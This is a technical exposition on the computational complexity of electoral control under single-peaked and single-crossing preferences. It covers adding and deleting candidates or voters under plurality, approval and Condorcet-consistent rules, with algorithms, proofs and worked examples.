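Let 1 to m be all the candidates, registered and unregistered, in order along the axis. Let 0 and m + 1 be dummy registered candidates at the ends, whom every voter ranks below all the others. For h < i < j, let s(h, i, j) be the number of voters who prefer i to both h and j. By the neighbour lemma, this is i's score whenever h and j are i's neighbours among the candidates who stand.

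The guess is a pair of candidates, ℓ to the left of p and r to the right, with no registered candidate between ℓ and r apart from p. It fixes p's score at s(ℓ, p, r). For p to be the sole winner, every rival must score at most b = s(ℓ, p, r) − 1. (In the nonunique-winner model, b is simply p's score.)

Now consider the left side. For i < j ≤ p, let f(i, j) be the smallest number of newcomers among the candidates 1 to j for which

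- i and j both stand, with nobody standing between them, and
- every candidate from 1 to i who stands scores at most b.

If a registered candidate lies between i and j, or no choice of newcomers works, f(i, j) is infinite. Let cost(j) be 1 if j is unregistered and 0 if j is registered. When no registered candidate lies between 0 and j, f(0, j) = cost(j). For i ≥ 1, again with no registered candidate between i and j,

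f(i, j) = cost(j) + min { f(h, i) : h < i and s(h, i, j) ≤ b }.

The recurrence tries each possible left neighbour h of i. The neighbours h and j determine i's score, and the condition s(h, i, j) ≤ b ensures that it doesn't exceed the ceiling. Choices further left affect neither i's score nor anything to the right of i, so for each pair (h, i) the algorithm needs only the one with the fewest newcomers. Without the neighbour lemma, it would have to store the whole set of newcomers chosen so far.

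The left side needs f(ℓ, p) newcomers, and the mirror image of the same recurrence gives the number needed on the right. The chair can make p win exactly when the two numbers add up to at most k for some guess. A table has fewer than m² entries, each of which needs at most m comparisons, and there are fewer than m² guesses. Apart from counting the values of s, the total is at most m⁵ steps, or about 300 million for 50 candidates. The algorithm can use any axis that fits the votes, because the choice does not affect whether p can win.

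### An example that fits both patterns

In this ten-voter election, p and q are registered, and the chair may add t and s.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | ptsq |
| 3–4 | tpsq |
| 5–7 | stqp |
| 8–10 | qstp |

The votes are single-peaked on the axis p, t, s, q, and single-crossing in the order listed in the table. If the chair adds no candidates, q beats p by six votes to four. Because p is at the left end of the axis, the chair only has to guess p's right neighbour.

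| Right neighbour of p | p's score | Ceiling b | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| q (nobody added) | 4 | 3 | q has 6 |
| s | 4 | 3 | s has 3 and q has 3 |
| t | 2 | 1 | t has 5, or 2 if s stands as well |

Only the second guess works. On the right side, the recurrence starts with q, which scores 3 when s is next to it, within the ceiling. It then checks s, which also scores 3 between p and q. This solution adds one candidate, and p wins with 4 votes to 3 each for q and s.

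The two newcomers have opposite effects because t lies between p and s. Voters 3 and 4 prefer t to p, so p loses them whenever t runs. They prefer p to s, so s takes votes only from q. With both newcomers, p and t have two votes each and s and q have three each. A chair who adds as many candidates as the budget allows can therefore do worse than one who adds only s.

### Deleting candidates along an axis

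Deleting a candidate never lowers another candidate's score, because voters who lose their favourite move to someone else. The chair deletes candidates to raise p's score and to remove rivals who are still too strong.

Deleting a candidate can raise p's score only if that candidate is next to p. If the chair removes the i nearest candidates on p's left and the j nearest on the right, p's new neighbours determine its score, regardless of which candidates further away are deleted. The algorithm of Faliszewski and colleagues tries every pair (i, j), at most m² in total. For each pair, it repeatedly deletes any rival who has at least as many votes as p, until no such rival is left. It accepts if some pair leads to at most k deletions.

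To see why this finds a smallest solution, let D be a smallest successful set of deletions, and consider the pair (i, j) that matches the deletions in D directly around p. After these deletions, p already has its final score. Any rival that now has at least as many votes as p must be in D, because further deletions would not reduce that rival's score. The same holds for each rival deleted afterwards, so the algorithm deletes only candidates in D.

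If all four candidates in the example are registered, the scores are p 2, t 2, s 3 and q 3. With j = 1, the algorithm deletes t first, which gives p four votes against three each for s and q, and it stops there. With i = j = 0, the outcome depends on the order of deletion, because all three rivals have at least as many votes as p. If the algorithm starts with t, it stops after one deletion, but if it starts with s or q, it deletes all three. With single-peaked preferences, a few nested loops find a smallest solution, whereas in a general election even finding one close to the smallest may be infeasible.

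### First-place voters form a block

The corresponding result for single-crossing elections, from 2014, needs a different argument because the neighbour lemma does not hold for them. For example, six voters, in order, could have the rankings axbcd, xabcd, xbacd, xcbda, xdcba and dxcba. Each pair of candidates switches order at most once along the list. Without x, a and d have two votes each and b and c have one each. If x joins, x has four votes and a and d have one each, so x takes votes from all four other candidates.

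The order of the voters limits the effect of a new candidate in another way. In a single-crossing order, the voters who rank a given candidate first form an unbroken block, whichever candidates stand. If a voter who ranks b first stood between two voters who rank a first, the preference between a and b would switch twice along the order, and single-crossing allows only one switch. In the example, x's block covers voters 2 to 5, which takes every voter from b and c and one voter each from a and d.

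So the candidates who have any votes can be ordered by their blocks of voters, as if along an axis. But this order depends on who stands, since b and c lose all their votes when x joins. The algorithm therefore works along the order of the voters instead.

### The single-crossing algorithm

Suppose for now that none of the unregistered candidates would take a vote from p. Then p's score is fixed, and the chair has to bring every rival's score below it.

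The visibility interval of an unregistered candidate c is the set of voters who would rank c first if c alone joined the registered candidates. These voters are consecutive by the block lemma. When other candidates join too, c may lose some of these voters but cannot gain new ones.

The algorithm processes the unregistered candidates in the order in which their intervals end. If two intervals end at the same voter, the candidate whom that voter likes less comes first. Among the newcomers added, the last in this order gets the vote of the last voter in their interval. That voter prefers some registered candidate to any newcomer whose interval ended earlier, and prefers the last newcomer to that registered candidate. The voter also prefers the last newcomer to any other newcomer whose interval ends there, because of the tie-breaking rule.

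Let g(u, c, v) be the smallest possible value of the highest rival score, counted over voters 1 to v only, when the chair adds exactly u candidates, c is the last of them in the order, and voter v's vote goes to c. To compute it, the algorithm considers how c's interval relates to that of an earlier newcomer c′:

- The intervals do not overlap. Voters up to the end of the interval of c′ contribute g(u − 1, c′, v′), where v′ is the last voter in that interval. After v′, only c and the registered candidates compete.
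- The intervals overlap and that of c′ starts first. The voters switch from c′ to c once. If t is the last voter who prefers c′, the voters up to t contribute g(u − 1, c′, t), and after t only c and the registered candidates compete.
- The interval of c′ lies inside that of c. Voters at both ends of c's interval prefer c to c′, and the pair can switch only once, so everyone in between prefers c as well. Hence c′ gets no votes and only counts towards u.

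(If both intervals start at the same voter, that voter's preference between c and c′ decides whether the second or the third case applies.)

In the first two cases, g(u, c, v) is the larger of the two parts, minimised over the choice of c′. Taking the larger part is enough because c′ gets the vote at the point where the parts meet. By the block lemma, no registered candidate can have votes on both sides of that point, so the algorithm never has to add scores from the two parts. It needs to store only the last newcomer and the last voter, much as the single-peaked algorithm stores only two neighbours.

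After the last newcomer's interval ends, the remaining voters choose among the registered candidates. The algorithm includes these candidates' scores, takes the best value for each u, and compares it with p's score.

In general, some newcomers take votes from p. Since p's remaining voters must still form a block, newcomers can only cut p's old block from its two ends. At most two of them matter for p's score, the one who cuts furthest from the left and the one who cuts furthest from the right. The algorithm tries every choice of up to two unregistered candidates for these roles and treats them as registered. For each choice, it discards every other unregistered candidate who would still take a vote from p, then fills in the table with the remaining budget.

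With n voters and |A| unregistered candidates, filling one table takes on the order of n²|A|⁴ steps, and there may be nearly |A|² pairs to try. For 1,000 voters and 50 unregistered candidates, the bound for one table is about 6 × 10¹² steps. The problem is in P, but this bound is much less practical than the one for single-peaked elections.

In the ten-voter example, p's block is voters 1–4 and q's is voters 5–10. The visibility interval of t is voters 3–7, and that of s is voters 5–7. If no newcomer cuts into p's block, the algorithm discards t and keeps s. Then p wins with four votes, against three each for s (voters 5–7) and q (voters 8–10). If t cuts into p's block, p keeps only two votes. Adding s as well splits the overlapping intervals of t and s after voter 4, which leaves t with voters 3–4 and s with voters 5–7. With or without s, some rival has at least three votes, so p loses.

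The table counts exactly u newcomers, rather than at most u, so that the same algorithm also solves deletion. Deleting at most k of p's m − 1 rivals is the same as starting with p alone and bringing back at least m − 1 − k of them, so the algorithm checks each possible number. Counting "at most" u wouldn't work for deletion, because p always wins if no rivals return.

### Three newcomers are enough to stop a candidate

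Destructive control by adding candidates is much simpler under both single-peaked and single-crossing preferences. If any set of added candidates can stop a candidate d from being the sole winner, some set of at most three can.

For single-peaked preferences, Faliszewski and colleagues start from a successful set of newcomers of any size, with which some candidate c has at least as many votes as d. They then remove every newcomer other than c and d's two neighbours, so at most three newcomers remain. Since d still has the same neighbours, its score is unchanged. The score of c cannot fall, because removing candidates never reduces the votes of those who remain. So c still has at least as many votes as d.

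The same idea works for single-crossing preferences if d has any votes left. The candidates to keep are then the favourites of the voters just before and after d's block, rather than d's neighbours. These two voters still prefer someone else to d, so the block cannot grow past them. If d has no votes left, keeping two other candidates is enough to hold d at zero. The voters who prefer a given candidate to d form an unbroken run from one end of the voter order. If we keep the candidate whose run reaches furthest from the left and the one whose run reaches furthest from the right, every voter prefers at least one of them to d.

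Three is the best possible bound. Let d and e be registered and a, b and c unregistered, with thirteen voters:

- three rank adbce
- four rank dabce
- one ranks bdcea
- two rank cbdea
- two rank cebda
- one ranks ecbda

These votes are single-peaked on the axis a, d, b, c, e and single-crossing in the order listed.

| Newcomers | a | d | b | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 10 | – | – | 3 |
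| a and b | 3 | 4 | 3 | – | 3 |
| a and c | 3 | 5 | – | 4 | 1 |
| b and c | – | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| a, b and c | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If the chair adds only one newcomer, d has at least seven votes and nobody else has more than four. The chair must add all three to bring d down to a tie, which counts as success in the unique-winner model. Candidates a and b take votes from d on either side, and c collects enough votes to tie with d.

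The chair can therefore try every set of up to three unregistered candidates. With 50 to choose from, there are 20,876 such sets, compared with about 10¹⁵ sets of any size.

Deletion has no such bound, but it is still easy. For single-peaked preferences, the chair picks a rival c and deletes candidates directly around c on the axis, never d, to raise c's score. Other deletions do nothing for c and may help d. The chair can therefore solve the problem by trying every rival c and every pair (i, j), where i and j are the numbers of candidates deleted to c's left and right. For single-crossing preferences, the chair runs the constructive algorithm once for each rival, with the conditions that d must stay and that a tie for first place is enough.

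### Coalitions and parties

The same locality helps when the chair favors a group of candidates. In *Control for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections*, Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2025) study parliaments where each party's share of seats equals its share of first places. The chair wants a coalition to reach a target share of seats, either by adding coalition parties or by deleting opposition parties. For unrestricted preferences, both problems are W[1]-hard or worse when parameterized by the number of parties added or deleted. Both can be solved in polynomial time when parties and voters are points on a line and voters prefer nearer parties, a special case of both single-peaked and single-crossing preferences.

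To add parties, the algorithm divides the line into stretches of only coalition parties, separated by opposition parties. New parties in one stretch do not affect the coalition's votes in another. Within a stretch, only the leftmost and rightmost added parties matter to the coalition's total, because any voter whose favourite lies between them prefers at least one of the two to every opposition party. So the algorithm computes the best result in each stretch with zero, one or two additions, then divides the allowed additions among the stretches.

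Locality does not always make control easy. If the chair also wants one favoured party to hold a given share of the coalition's votes, the coalition must win enough votes to reach its target but not so many that the favoured party's share falls too low. The chair must therefore add candidates whose effects sum to a number in a narrow range. Barr and colleagues prove, by reduction from a subset-sum problem, that this is NP-hard when the input gives only the number of voters of each type. A polynomial-time algorithm exists if the input lists every voter separately.

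When each party must instead nominate exactly one of its own candidates, choices at distant points of the axis depend on one another. Deciding whether a party can win under plurality then remains NP-hard even when votes are both single-peaked and single-crossing, as *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) notes.

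## Why does adding or deleting voters under approval voting become easy?

Constructive control by adding voters and constructive control by deleting voters are the only types of control considered here that are NP-hard under approval voting. Both are easy under plurality. Under approval voting, both can be solved in polynomial time if the ballots are single-peaked, meaning that each voter approves an unbroken stretch of the axis. They can also be solved in polynomial time if the ballots satisfy voter interval, meaning that the voters can be ordered so that each candidate's approvers form an unbroken block.

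### Why the problem is hard in general

Adding a voter who does not approve p never helps the chair, so the chair need only consider voters who approve p. Each such voter adds one vote to p and to every other candidate they approve, so p's score rises only relative to the candidates they do not approve.

Let s(c) be candidate c's current score, and call s(c) − s(p) + 1 the quota of c. Bui and colleagues write the chair's task in these terms. To make p the sole winner by adding voters, the chair must add, for each rival c with a positive quota, at least as many ballots containing p but not c as c's quota. Rivals with a quota of zero or less are already behind p and can never gain more than p does. For deletion, the useful ballots are those without p, and the chair must delete at least as many of them containing c as c's quota. In the nonunique-winner model, every quota is one smaller. In both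 problems the chair wants the smallest collection of ballots that meets every quota.

The problem is difficult because each ballot counts towards the quotas of a different group of rivals, and these groups may overlap in any way. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use this in a reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem of deciding, given 3k items and a list of triples of them, whether some k triples contain every item exactly once. In the election, the items are p's rivals. There are k − 2 registered voters, who approve every item but not p, and one unregistered voter for each triple, who approves p and the triple's three items. The chair may add k voters.

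Each item has a quota of k − 1, so if the chair adds k ballots, at most one of them may contain any given item. The k ballots contain 3k items, counted with repeats, so each item must appear exactly once, and the chair has to find k triples that don't overlap. Adding only k − 1 voters fails because none of their ballots could contain any item. For deletion, Hemaspaandra and colleagues give all candidates the same score, so every item has a quota of 1 and the k deleted triples must cover all the items.

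Bui and colleagues also turn any instance of Set Cover, the problem of covering all items with as few of the given sets as possible, into an election with no registered voters. For each set, one unregistered voter approves every candidate outside it. This shows that the logarithmic approximation for these problems is the best possible unless P = NP. A small budget doesn't help in general either. Yang and Guo (2013), in *The Control Complexity of r-Approval*, cite proofs that adding voters is W[1]-hard, and deleting voters W[2]-hard, when the budget is the parameter.

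### Adding voters along an axis

If the ballots are single-peaked, every useful ballot approves a stretch of the axis that contains p. This rules out the election built from triples, because a stretch of p and three other candidates can lie in only four positions, and at most two such stretches can have only p in common.

The chair may still have to choose between a ballot that extends further to the left and one that extends further to the right. The first is better against rivals on the right, and the second against rivals on the left. Faliszewski and colleagues showed that a greedy algorithm can make this choice safely.

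The chair can ignore all but the dangerous rivals, meaning those whose quota is positive and larger than the quota of every candidate between them and p. Suppose x lies beyond y on the same side of p, and x's quota is no larger than y's. Each ballot approves an unbroken stretch of candidates, so every added ballot that approves p but not y also leaves out x. Meeting y's quota therefore meets x's too.

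The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Take the nearest dangerous rival r on the right. Consider the unregistered ballots that contain p but stop short of r.
2. Add as many of these as r's quota requires, starting with the ballots that reach least far to the left.
3. Do the same for the next dangerous rival on the right, and so on. When none is left, turn the axis around and deal with the rivals on the left that are still dangerous.

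If the suitable ballots run out, or the additions exceed the budget, the chair cannot succeed.

To see why the choice in step 2 is safe, let b be the first ballot the algorithm adds, and let S be any successful set of additions that does not contain b. Since r's quota is positive, S contains some ballot b′ that also stops short of r. We can then replace b′ with b.

- On the left, b reaches no further than b′, so no candidate there gains a vote from the exchange.
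- Neither ballot contains r or anyone beyond r, so nothing changes for them.
- The candidates between p and r started with fewer votes than p, and every added ballot contains p, so they stay behind.

The new set is as large as S and also succeeds. After the chair adds b, the remaining problem has the same form with a budget one smaller, so the same argument applies to every later step.

The order in which the chair deals with the rivals also matters. Faliszewski and colleagues give an example in which p has 2 votes, a nearby rival has 3 and a more distant rival on the same side has 7. If the chair starts with the strongest rival and adds six ballots that contain p and the nearby rival but not the distant one, p passes the distant rival by 8 votes to 7, but the nearby rival rises to 9. Meeting the nearby rival's quota first prevents this, because every ballot that contains p but not the nearby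 rival also leaves out the distant one, so it helps p against both. The total number of ballots needed for the right side is therefore the largest quota on that side. The chair can choose only how much these ballots also help p against rivals on the left.

In a small example, the axis is l, p, r₁, r₂. Six registered voters approve {l}, {l, p}, {l, p}, {r₁, r₂}, {r₂} and {r₂}, so l, p, r₁ and r₂ score 3, 2, 1 and 3. Four unregistered voters approve {l, p}, {p, r₁}, {l, p, r₁} and {p, r₁, r₂}. Candidates l and r₂ are dangerous, each with a quota of 2, and r₁ is not.

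Three ballots do not reach r₂, and the chair needs two of them. The algorithm first picks {p, r₁}, the only one without l. The other two both contain l, so it can pick either one.

| Ballot added | l | p | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| {p, r₁} | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| {l, p} | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| {p, r₁, r₂} | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

After two additions, p is ahead of r₂ but tied with l, and adding one ballot without l makes p win. Three is the minimum because p needs two ballots without l and two without r₂, and only {p, r₁} omits both. A chair who starts with {l, p} and {l, p, r₁} also puts p ahead of r₂, but raises l to 5 votes against p's 4. That chair must then add both remaining ballots, for a total of four.

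The algorithm uses the registered ballots only to compute the scores. Faliszewski and colleagues noted in their 2011 work on nearly single-peaked electorates that the registered voters therefore need not fit the axis, as long as the unregistered ones do. The algorithm also works if the input lists each distinct ballot once with the number of voters who cast it, because it can take many copies of a ballot in one step.

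### Deleting voters along an axis

Deletion is simpler in that p's score stays fixed and the chair can treat the two sides of p as separate problems. The chair deletes only ballots that do not contain p, and each of these covers a stretch of the axis entirely to the left or right of p.

On the right, the chair finds the nearest rival r with a positive quota and considers the ballots that contain r but not p. All of them begin between p and r. The chair deletes as many as r's quota requires, starting with those that reach furthest right. The exchange argument mirrors the previous one. If two ballots both contain r and the first reaches at least as far right as the second, then the first contains every candidate from r rightwards that the second does. The candidates between p and r are already behind p, and no deletion can help them. Replacing the second ballot with the first in any successful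 set of deletions therefore keeps the set successful.

When deleting voters, however, the chair must recompute the quotas after each rival, because the shortcut for ignoring rivals no longer works. A deleted ballot may approve a nearby rival but not a distant one, so beating the first does not guarantee beating the second. For example, suppose the axis is p, a, b, c and there are seven voters, of whom two approve only p and the others approve {a}, {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {b, c} and {c}. Each rival has 3 votes to p's 2, so each has a quota of 2, but only a would count as dangerous by the earlier definition.

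To beat a, the chair deletes {a, b, c} and {a, b}, the two ballots with a that reach furthest. This leaves a and b with one vote each, but c still has two and ties with p. Deleting either {b, c} or {c} breaks the tie, for a total of three deletions. If the chair had started with {a} and {a, b}, b and c would have had 2 and 3 votes, and the chair would have needed four deletions in total.

### When the voters line up instead

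When the candidates are ordered on an axis, each ballot is an interval and each rival is a point inside or outside it. Under voter interval preferences, the voters are ordered instead, so each voter is a point and each rival's approvers form an interval. The chair has to delete as few voters as possible while removing enough from every rival's interval.

The chair sets aside the voters who approve p, since deleting them never helps. Among the remaining voters, each rival's approvers still form an unbroken block. The chair then proceeds greedily, taking the rival with a positive quota whose last approver comes earliest in the voter order and deleting that rival's approvers from the last one backwards until the quota is met. The chair recomputes the quotas and repeats. If some rival has too few approvers left to delete, p cannot become the sole winner.

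Suppose that c is the rival chosen in this way, and that voters i and j both approve c, with i before j. Let d be any other rival with a positive quota whom i approves. Block d includes i and ends no earlier than block c, so it also includes j. Voter j therefore approves every rival with a positive quota whom i approves, so deleting j is at least as good as deleting i.

This example has eight voters, listed in the voter order:

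| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | a | a, b | b, c | b, c | b, d | d | p | p |

The ballots do not fit any axis, because b would have to be next to a, c and d. The algorithms of the previous sections therefore do not apply. Candidate b has 4 votes and every other candidate has 2, so b has a quota of 3 and a, c and d have a quota of 1 each.

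Candidate a's block ends first, so the chair deletes voter 2, which also reduces b's quota to 2. The block for c ends next, and deleting voter 4 reduces b's quota to 1. The chair then deletes b's last approver, voter 5, which meets the quotas of both b and d. Each rival now has one vote and p has two. Three deletions are the minimum, since b alone requires three. If the chair had instead started with b, the strongest rival, and deleted its last three approvers, voters 3, 4 and 5, then a would still tie with p and a fourth deletion would be necessary.

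The chair can treat adding voters as a problem of deleting them. The chair first discards the unregistered voters who do not approve p, leaving w voters. If w is at most k, the chair adds them all and checks whether p wins. Otherwise the chair can assume that exactly k voters join, because adding a voter who approves p never hurts p. This is the same as adding all w voters and then removing w − k of them, so p's final score is its score with all w added, minus w − k. For each rival, the chair subtracts p's final score from the rival's score with all w added, then adds one. At least that many of the rival's approvers among the w voters must be removed. The greedy rule finds the smallest set of removals that meets this requirement for every rival. If the set has more than w − k voters, p cannot win. If it has fewer, the chair removes any others to make up the number.

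For example, let three registered voters approve {a}, {b} and {a, b, p}, and let five unregistered voters approve, in order, {a, p}, {a, p}, {a, b, p}, {b, p} and {b, p}. The chair may add four. With all five added, p would have 6 votes and a and b would have 5 each. The chair must leave out one voter, which takes p down to 5, so a and b must each lose a vote. The last unregistered voter who approves a is the third, who also approves b. Without this voter, p wins with 5 votes to 4 each for a and b. Leaving out anyone else would tie p with a or b.

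### The same result from linear programming

A more general reason why unbroken stretches make covering problems easy comes from linear programming. Suppose a table has a row for each rival and a column for each useful ballot, with a 1 where the ballot counts towards the rival's quota and a 0 elsewhere. Finding the smallest set of ballots that meets all the quotas is then an integer program, and integer programs are NP-hard in general. If the chair could add or delete fractions of a voter, the problem would be a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. However, the best fractional solution usually isn't in whole numbers.

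The relevant exception is a table whose ones are adjacent in every row, or in every column, after a suitable reordering. Such a table is totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1. If the quotas are also whole numbers, the linear program has a best solution in whole numbers, provided it has any solution. *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity* (2016) uses total unimodularity to compute the winners of committee elections.

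For deletion, the tables have this form almost by definition. A ballot counts against the rivals it contains, which are adjacent on the axis, and under voter interval the voters who count against a rival are adjacent in the voter order. Adding voters on an axis takes one more step, because a ballot then counts against the rivals it leaves out, which can lie beyond both of its ends. These rivals form a single block if we list all the rivals from p rightwards to the end of the axis, and then from the far left end back towards p.

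The linear program is slower than the greedy algorithms, but it still works if some voters cost the chair more to add or delete than others, since the costs change only the quantity to minimise. The greedy exchange would fail there, because it might replace a lower-cost voter with a higher-cost one.

Both methods find one best set of voters. Counting how many sets succeed is a different task, useful for estimating p's chances when turnout is uncertain. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* (2014) proves that this counting is #P-complete for unrestricted ballots, the counterpart of NP-completeness for counting problems. For single-peaked preferences, it gives polynomial-time algorithms under Condorcet but reports failed attempts to find one for approval voting.

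### r-approval

Under r-approval with single-peaked rankings, each voter's top r candidates are consecutive on the axis, so the two greedy algorithms work without change for every r, even if r grows with the number of candidates. For unrestricted rankings, Yongjie Yang and Jiong Guo report that adding voters is NP-complete for every fixed r of 4 or more, and deleting voters is NP-complete for every fixed r of 3 or more.

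The greedy choice is especially simple here because all stretches have the same length. Among ballots that contain p, those that reach further right reach less far left. Against a rival on the right, the chair therefore starts with the ballots that end closest to that rival without including it.

An extreme case is veto, where each voter gives a point to everyone except their last choice. Elkind and colleagues note that deleting voters under veto is NP-complete in general but solvable in polynomial time for single-peaked rankings. With four or more candidates on an axis, the problem is trivial because only the two end candidates can come last. All the others get a point from every voter and tie, so nobody can be the sole winner.

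The argument requires each voter to approve a single stretch of candidates. It fails for voters with two peaks, because their top r candidates may form two separate stretches. The voter-interval algorithm also does not extend directly to r-approval with single-crossing rankings, because these rankings can produce ballots that violate voter interval. For example, the votes abc, cab and cba are single-crossing, but their 2-approval ballots violate voter interval.

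## Why does voter control become easy under Condorcet and related rules?

Under the Condorcet rule, as under approval voting, constructive control by adding voters or by deleting voters is NP-hard for unrestricted preferences, while every other form of control by adding or deleting voters or candidates is easy or impossible. If preferences are single-peaked or single-crossing, the chair can solve both problems by counting three groups of voters. Voter control becomes easy in the same way under many other rules that compare candidates head to head.

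### Why the problem is hard in general

A voter who helps p against one rival may hurt p against another. An election can therefore encode Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem of choosing k triples that cover 3k items without overlapping. The candidates are p, a strong rival d and the 3k items. There are k − 1 registered voters, who all rank d first, p second and the items below. For each triple, one unregistered voter ranks the items outside the triple first, then p, then the triple's items, then d. The chair may add k voters.

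For p to beat d, the chair must add all k new voters, and p then wins by k votes to k − 1. In the contest between p and an item x, the k − 1 registered voters prefer p. If none of the chosen triples contains x, all k new voters prefer x, and p loses by one vote. If one of the triples contains x, p wins by k votes to k − 1. The chosen triples must therefore together contain all 3k items, and k triples can do so only if they don't overlap.

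The chair's preferred candidate here has to win 3k + 1 pairwise contests at once, and each added voter helps in some and hurts in others. With one-dimensional preferences, at most two contests matter.

### Three groups of voters

In a single-peaked election, let L be the number of voters whose favourite is left of p on the axis, P the number who rank p first, and R the number whose favourite is right of p. In a single-crossing election, L and R are the numbers of voters before and after the block who rank p first.

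By the median voter result, p is the Condorcet winner exactly when the middle voter ranks p first, or both middle voters do if the number of voters is even. This happens exactly when L and R are each less than half of all the voters. Since L < P + R and R < P + L must both hold, the condition is the same as

P > |L − R|.

In both domains, the voters who prefer a given rival to p are either all among the L voters to the left of the block that ranks p first or all among the R voters to its right. A rival therefore gets at most L or R votes against p, depending on its side. On each side, one rival gets all of these votes. In a single-peaked election it is p's neighbour on that side of the axis, and in a single-crossing election it is the favourite of the voter next to p's block on that side. So p beats every rival if it beats these two.

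### Deleting voters

Suppose p is not the Condorcet winner but at least one voter ranks p first. Let s = |L − R| − P + 1 be the shortfall that the chair must reduce to zero. Deleting a voter from the larger outer group lowers s by one, and deleting any other voter raises it. The chair therefore needs exactly s deletions, all from the larger group, and succeeds if s is at most k. If nobody ranks p first, no deletion can make p the Condorcet winner.

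For example, suppose five voters rank apb, two rank pab and two rank bpa. These votes are single-peaked on the axis a, p, b and single-crossing in the order listed. Candidate p loses to a by five votes to four, so the shortfall is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2.

| Voters deleted from the left group | L | P | R | a against p | p against b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5–4 | 7–2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4–4 | 6–2 |
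| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–2 |

One deletion leaves p tied with a, so there is no Condorcet winner, and a second makes p win.

Under approval voting, the chair has to choose carefully among the ballots that help p because they cover different rivals. Here, all voters in the larger group are equally useful to the chair, even if their full rankings differ.

For destructive control, the chair needs only the same numbers. If p is the Condorcet winner, the chair can prevent this by deleting P − |L − R| of p's supporters, and no smaller number works. In the last row of the table, this number is one.

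### Adding voters

When adding voters, the chair can use unregistered voters who rank p first or belong to the smaller outer group. Each one lowers the shortfall by one, so the chair again needs exactly s of them. Adding p's supporters first is safest, because p cannot win without at least one. If no registered or unregistered voter ranks p first, control is impossible.

In the example, the chair could add two voters who rank p first, two who rank b first, or one of each. Adding two more bpa voters gives first-place counts of 5 for a, 2 for p and 4 for b. Candidate p then beats a by 6 votes to 5 and b by 7 to 4, despite having the fewest first places. The chair can thus make p win by adding only voters who rank b first.

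*Bypassing Combinatorial Protections* (Brandt, Brill and colleagues, 2015) proves that both types of voter control are in P for single-peaked elections. The 2014 work gives the same greedy algorithms for single-crossing elections.

Counting works because voters in the same group are interchangeable. Brandt and colleagues also studied bribery with a fixed budget, where the briber wants no candidate to beat p. In single-peaked elections, this problem is easy if voters differ only in weight, because the briber can start with the heaviest, or only in price, because the briber can start with the cheapest. If voters differ in both, the problem is NP-complete because it contains Knapsack, the problem of packing enough value into a limited weight.

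### Rules that elect the unbeaten candidates

A weak Condorcet winner beats or ties every rival head to head. In a single-peaked election, p is a weak Condorcet winner exactly when neither outer group has more than half the voters, that is, when P ≥ |L − R|. The chair therefore needs one voter fewer than before. In the example, one deletion is enough. Even a candidate whom nobody ranks first can be a weak Condorcet winner if L = R.

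Brandt and colleagues handle many rules at once. They call a rule weakCondorcet-consistent if it elects exactly the weak Condorcet winners whenever there is at least one. A single-peaked election always has one, because no candidate beats the favourite of a middle voter. All such rules therefore elect the same candidates in a single-peaked election. Adding or deleting voters keeps the election single-peaked, so one algorithm solves voter control for all of them. In the unique-winner model, the chair can use the Condorcet algorithm, because a candidate is the only weak Condorcet winner of a single-peaked election exactly when it is the Condorcet winner.

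It is enough for a rule to have the property on single-peaked elections. This adds several rules that lack it in general.

| Rule | Who wins | Elects exactly the weak Condorcet winners |
|---|---|---|
| Llull (Copeland^1) | most rivals beaten or tied | whenever there are any |
| Maximin | highest score in the worst contest | whenever there are any |
| Young | fewest voter deletions needed to become a weak Condorcet winner | whenever there are any |
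| weakDodgson | fewest swaps of adjacent candidates in the votes needed to become a weak Condorcet winner | whenever there are any |
| weakBlack | the weak Condorcet winners, or the Borda winners if there are none | whenever there are any |
| Fishburn | everyone except those with a rival who loses to only some of the same candidates | whenever there are any |
| Kemeny | top of a ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters | in single-peaked elections |
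| Schwartz | everyone except those whom a rival reaches by a chain of majority wins with no chain back | in single-peaked elections |
| Nanson, as modified by Fishburn or Schwartz | last left after repeated removal of the lowest, or the below-average, Borda scores | in single-peaked elections |
| Copeland^α with α < 1 | highest Copeland^α score | no |
| strongYoung, Dodgson, Black | as Young, weakDodgson and weakBlack, but with Condorcet winners | no |
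| Nanson, original version | as above, but average scores also go out | no |

Under Llull's rule, an unbeaten candidate gets a point from every contest, and a candidate who loses any contest gets fewer. Under maximin, an unbeaten candidate has the support of at least half the voters in every contest, and a beaten one falls below half in at least one. Kemeny's rule elects the unbeaten candidates because majority preferences in a single-peaked election contain no cycles. Some ranking therefore agrees with every strict majority, and no ranking has fewer disagreements with the voters. The candidates who can top such a ranking are exactly the unbeaten ones.

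For unrestricted preferences, constructive voter control is NP-hard under both maximin and Llull's rule. Faliszewski and colleagues proved this for deleting voters under Llull's rule. If preferences are single-peaked, the chair needs only the numbers of voters whose favorite candidate is to the left of the chair's preferred candidate on the axis (L), is that candidate (P), or is to the right (R).

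### Splitting the voters into two groups

Brandt and colleagues applied the same idea to control by partition of voters. The chair splits the voters into two groups, each group holds a preliminary election, and the winners meet in a final in which everybody votes. Deciding whether the chair can succeed is NP-complete for unrestricted preferences under both the Condorcet rule and Llull's rule. There are about 10³⁰ ways to split 100 voters.

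Under the Condorcet rule, p wins overall if p wins one group and the other group elects p, nobody, or a candidate c whom p beats. Brandt and colleagues' algorithm tries each possible c and divides the axis into five regions: p, c, the candidates between them, those beyond p, and those beyond c. Whether p or c wins a group depends only on how many of its voters have their favourite in each region, so the algorithm tries combinations of these five counts instead of sets of voters. For 100 voters and a given c, there are at most 21⁵ combinations, or about four million. If the favourites of the other group's two middle voters fall in the same region, other than p or c, the algorithm also checks whether it can choose voters with two different favourites there, so that the group elects nobody.

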